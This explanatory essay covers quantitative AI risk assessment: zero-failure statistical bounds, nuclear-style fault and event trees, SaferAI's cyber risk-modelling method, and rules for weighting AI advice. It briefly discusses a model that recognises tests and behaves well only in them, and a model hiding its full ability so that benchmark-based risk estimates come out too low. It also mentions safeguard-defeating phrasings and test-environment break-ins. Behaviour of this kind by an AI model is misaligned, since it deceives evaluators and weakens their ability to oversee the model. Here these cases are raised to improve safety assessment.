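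Here the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Across 9.7 million requests, that allows up to 14,550 harmful ones a day, more than the 10,900 in all the other ranges combined. The developer should therefore do most of its extra labelling in the range that looks safest. If it labelled 97,000 requests there and none were harmful, the bound would fall to 300 a day.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of the model itself. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3 million it could still be one in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such rates by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At 10 million queries a day, these rates would mean 100,000 and 10 expected failures a day, respectively.

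Few safety tests come close to 3 million trials. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives ten outputs per prompt as an example of a reasonable sampling budget. At that rate, 1,000 prompts produce 10,000 outputs, which have a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million fault. This is why *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that faults unseen in development will become prominent once a model is widely used.

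The rule also depends on an accurate count of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. If attempts at the same task nearly always have the same outcome, the developer has closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. A "0%" reported without the number of trials gives no bound, since it may be rounded.

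Even 3 million independent trials measure only the kind of use that the developer sampled. Suppose one strange phrasing defeats the safeguards every time, but ordinary users hit on it only once in 10 million requests. The tests will probably miss it, yet an attacker who finds it can send it 10,000 times a day, causing a thousand times as many failures as the bound seemed to allow. The rule can also fail if a model recognises tests and behaves well in every trial but badly elsewhere. More varied tests may not help much in that case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the tests together reveal only the behaviour that strategy allows.

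### Fault trees and event trees

Some disasters are too rare to count but would come about through failures that people can count. Few reactors have melted down, but generators and valves fail often enough to measure. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from such parts, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. It used two kinds of diagram:

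- An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward, depending on whether each safety system works.
- A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and then needs one of its two generators. Each fails to start 3% of the time, and in another 0.2% of cases a bad batch of fuel stops both. The fault tree gives the chance of losing both generators as 3% × 3% + 0.2%, or 0.29%. If engineers then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the event tree gives

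1/20 × 0.0029 × 1/10 = 0.0000145 a year

or one disaster in about 69,000 years.

No plant will run long enough for anyone to check that figure, but the tree is still useful for choosing improvements. A third generator would cut the risk by only 30%, because bad fuel would stop it too. Fuel testing that caught 90% of the bad batches that now get through would cut the risk by 62%.

Nuclear regulators also use deterministic rules, which require a safeguard whatever its estimated benefit. The single-failure criterion, roughly, requires a safety system to still work if any one component fails. Suppose a manufacturer offers a single generator that it expects to fail once in 10,000 starts. With the same risk of bad fuel, the chance of having no working generator would be 0.21%, lower than the existing pair's 0.29%. The criterion forbids the single generator anyway, which protects the plant if the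 manufacturer's estimate is wrong. But two generators that each failed 40% of the time could satisfy the criterion, and a probability calculation is needed to show how unreliable they are.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found this combination of guarantees and probabilities in all five industries they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They want the same for AI, but note that firm guarantees are hard to give for a system that was trained rather than designed part by part. A developer can at least apply the single-failure criterion to the equipment around the model. A test environment that stayed sealed when any one barrier failed might have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

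### A method for AI risks

In December 2025 researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published a method for building such trees for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, and a companion report applied them to cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories in the paper allow 560 combinations, and the researchers modelled nine, such as a ransomware attack on a small company.
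2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Divide the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate every number for a world without AI, using incident reports and past rates. As a check on one expert reviewer, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He disputed all three.
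4. Choose a benchmark to stand in for AI's skill at each step. The cyber report used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest tasks, and BountyBench, which tests whether AI can find, exploit or fix 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts what each number would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
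6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from her ranges and multiplies them. Thousands of repetitions give a distribution of yearly damage.

The fifth step is the least reliable one in getting from the data to the result. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried it on one probability, which experts put at 25% without AI. They thought the models of the time would raise it slightly, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would substantially help attackers. Neither benchmark tests skills such as deceiving a company's staff, so for some steps experts had to guess how a model good at hacking contests would do at quite different tasks.

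### What the cyber models showed

A shortage of expert time severely limited *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Only nine of the 43 specialists approached agreed to take part, and the ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts.

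Human experts and the AI both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase calculated from the AI's.

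AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine modelled scenarios. These results are based on the AI of October 2025, so they are of little use for judging the much stronger models of late 2026. In the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The researchers attributed this partly to the AI-simulated experts' reasoning that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges those experts gave. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where their best guess had hardly changed. Someone who saw only the totals could have concluded that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

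Murray and Quarks's team published the numbers so that other experts could see exactly where they disagreed, and advised against basing decisions on them yet.

### How uncertainty grows along a chain

A four-step attack shows why the totals are so uncertain. The attacker has to get into a network, reach the important machines, avoid detection and lock the files. Experts put the chance of each step, given success in the earlier ones, at 50%. They are 90% sure that the true chance is within a factor of 1.5 of this estimate, or between 33% and 75%. The best estimate for the whole attack is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

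| | Low | Best estimate | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 33% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Four steps, independent errors | 2.8% | 6.25% | 14% | 5 |
| Four steps, errors all in the same direction | 1.2% | 6.25% | 32% | 26 |

If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the factor of 1.5 grows to 1.5², or 2.25. If they all go the same way, it grows to 1.5⁴, or about 5. The true figure is probably in between. As Jackson and colleagues observe, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so someone who underestimates one skill is likely to underestimate the other. The cyber report preserved some of this correlation by using a single expert's values throughout each simulation run, since an expert who underestimates the risk at one step may underestimate it at the rest.

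With 100 attackers, five attempts each and $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $62.5 million a year. If each of these three numbers could be wrong by a factor of three and all the errors are independent, the 90% range is about $8 million to $490 million. Knowing the four probabilities exactly would only narrow that range to $9 million to $420 million. A team with a limited research budget should therefore start by finding out how many attackers there are and how often they try.

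### Comparing safeguards and approving a release

A developer can still choose between safeguards with a range that wide. Suppose it can afford either a filter that halves attackers' chance of getting into a network or account checks that deter a fifth of attackers. The filter cuts the expected damage by 50% and the checks by 20%, whether that damage would otherwise be $8 million or $490 million.

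This works only if the tree includes every important route. Suppose attackers can also get in with stolen passwords, which works half the time regardless of the filter. Their chance of getting in by either route is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. The filter lowers it to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, a cut of only 17%, so the account checks are now the better choice. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues' method leaves out the allowance that modellers often make for unlisted routes. Before trusting a ranking, the developer should ask people who attack systems for a living how they would get around each safeguard.

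Approving a release requires more. If the government's limit were $100 million a year, the range from $8 million to $490 million would not show whether the total was below it. The true total would also include scenarios that nobody modelled. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts, described by Jackson and colleagues, therefore warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason to stop a release, provided the estimates behind it are not too high, but one below the limit is no reason to allow a release, because the true risk could still exceed the limit.

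The whole calculation also depends on the benchmark scores. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model hid it, the estimates for every scenario would be too low. Murray and Barrett's team expect that this possibility would affect the results more than any other input if it were included in the calculation.

Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can argue about whether an aircraft meets that limit because they have long records for parts with known functions. AI developers have no comparable records, so for now a regulator should set a fixed minimum of safeguards, like the floor that improved the banks' models, and use a risk model's total only to demand more.

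### Checking a model without waiting for the disaster

Some of the workshop paper's authors, including Murray, had helped to develop the SaferAI method, and the paper openly discusses the method's problems. The models are static, while attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Detail can also give a false sense of accuracy. Dividing a scenario into ten factors instead of five raises the number of possible correlations from 10 to 45, and there is rarely data on any of them. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, an assumption the paper describes as seldom justified.

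The most basic problem is that the catastrophes have not happened, so nobody can compare the predictions with the outcomes. But researchers can test the parts of a model sooner. In an uplift study, they give some novices but not others access to an AI and compare how far each group gets with a task. Before the results of such a study come out, a team could write down its model's prediction for one step. One of the SaferAI models predicts that ransomware attacks per attacker will increase substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies would notice an increase that large. If AI reaches that level and the increase doesn't come, the team should revise the model.

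Simulated experts need a similar check. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had panels of AI models estimate how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, for which the answers are known, and compared the estimates with simple averages of past results. Beating those averages is a sensible minimum standard, since a panel that can't do so adds nothing. High correlation with the right answers would not be enough by itself, because estimates that are always ten times too low still correlate perfectly. Such estimates would be useful for ranking risks but dangerous for setting a limit. Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, and Jackson and colleagues expect this to matter more as the models get better at recognising evaluations.

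The workshop participants preferred to have several teams build separate models, when resources allow, rather than agree on one. If the models give very different totals but rank three safeguards in the same order, a developer can act on that ranking. The participants also thought teams should update their models when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much stronger AI, and not only on fixed dates.

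### Deciding how far to trust an AI's advice

An organisation that takes advice from an AI has to keep deciding how much weight to give it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, compared six ways of doing so in simulated financial markets. Each takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and a trusted reference:

decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference

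The simplest method keeps *α* fixed. Others set it according to the AI's stated confidence, its past reliability, or rules modelled on American banking guidance. A Bayesian shrinkage method pulls the decision towards the reference. The most complex method is a planner that estimates the market's hidden state and chooses *α* by looking ahead to later decisions.

Dixon scored them on a measure that rewards value from the AI and penalises risk, frequent changes and the work of supervision. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

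| Quality of the AI | Best method | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always poor | Shrinkage | −0.0016 | Planner | −0.0022 |
| Unstable | Planner | 0.0482 | Banking-style rules | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Planner | 0.0557 | Banking-style rules | 0.0077 |
| High | Planner | 0.0472 | Banking-style rules | −0.0042 |

Dixon concludes that simple methods can be enough in stable conditions, while the planner is worth its complexity when the AI's quality is changing. The claim about stable conditions rests on a narrow win for simple methods when the AI was always poor. When the AI was always good, which is also a stable condition, the planner won easily.

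The scoring favoured the planner, since it was built to pursue the same goals that the score rewards. On the Sharpe ratio, the measure used in the portfolio studies, the planner's average rank over the four settings was 3.00, tied with the method that relied on the AI's stated confidence. Dixon also replayed real market data while improving the AI's evidence step by step. The planner raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon aimed to test how the planner shares out authority, not to make money, but an organisation would want good returns as well as a sound division of authority.

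To track the hidden state, the planner also needs the probability that the state will change from one period to the next, which a real organisation might not know. Dixon supplied these probabilities, left learning them to future work, and did not report what happens when they are wrong. The other methods tracked the state in the same way, so the comparison between the methods tested is fair, but it doesn't include a rule that needs no model of how the state changes.

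How much this matters depends on how wrong the probabilities are. Suppose a laboratory is 95% sure that an AI is reliable, and the AI then gives a month of bad advice, which is three times as likely if it is unreliable. If the laboratory assumes a 1% chance each month that the AI switches between reliable and unreliable, it will still be 84% sure that the AI is reliable. If the true chance is 20%, because the developer keeps updating the AI, the laboratory should be only 53% sure. If its rule is to stop following the advice when its confidence falls below 70%, it should stop now, but with the wrong assumption it waits for a second bad month.

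Stopping after any bad month would have been fast enough, and it requires no estimate of how often the AI changes. But the laboratory would also stop needlessly whenever a reliable AI had an unlucky month. To choose between this rule and the planner, the laboratory could test both in one simulation where the AI changes at 20 times the planner's assumed rate and another where it changes at a twentieth of that rate. If the planner does better only when its assumed rate is right, the laboratory should use the simple rule until it has measured how often the AI changes.
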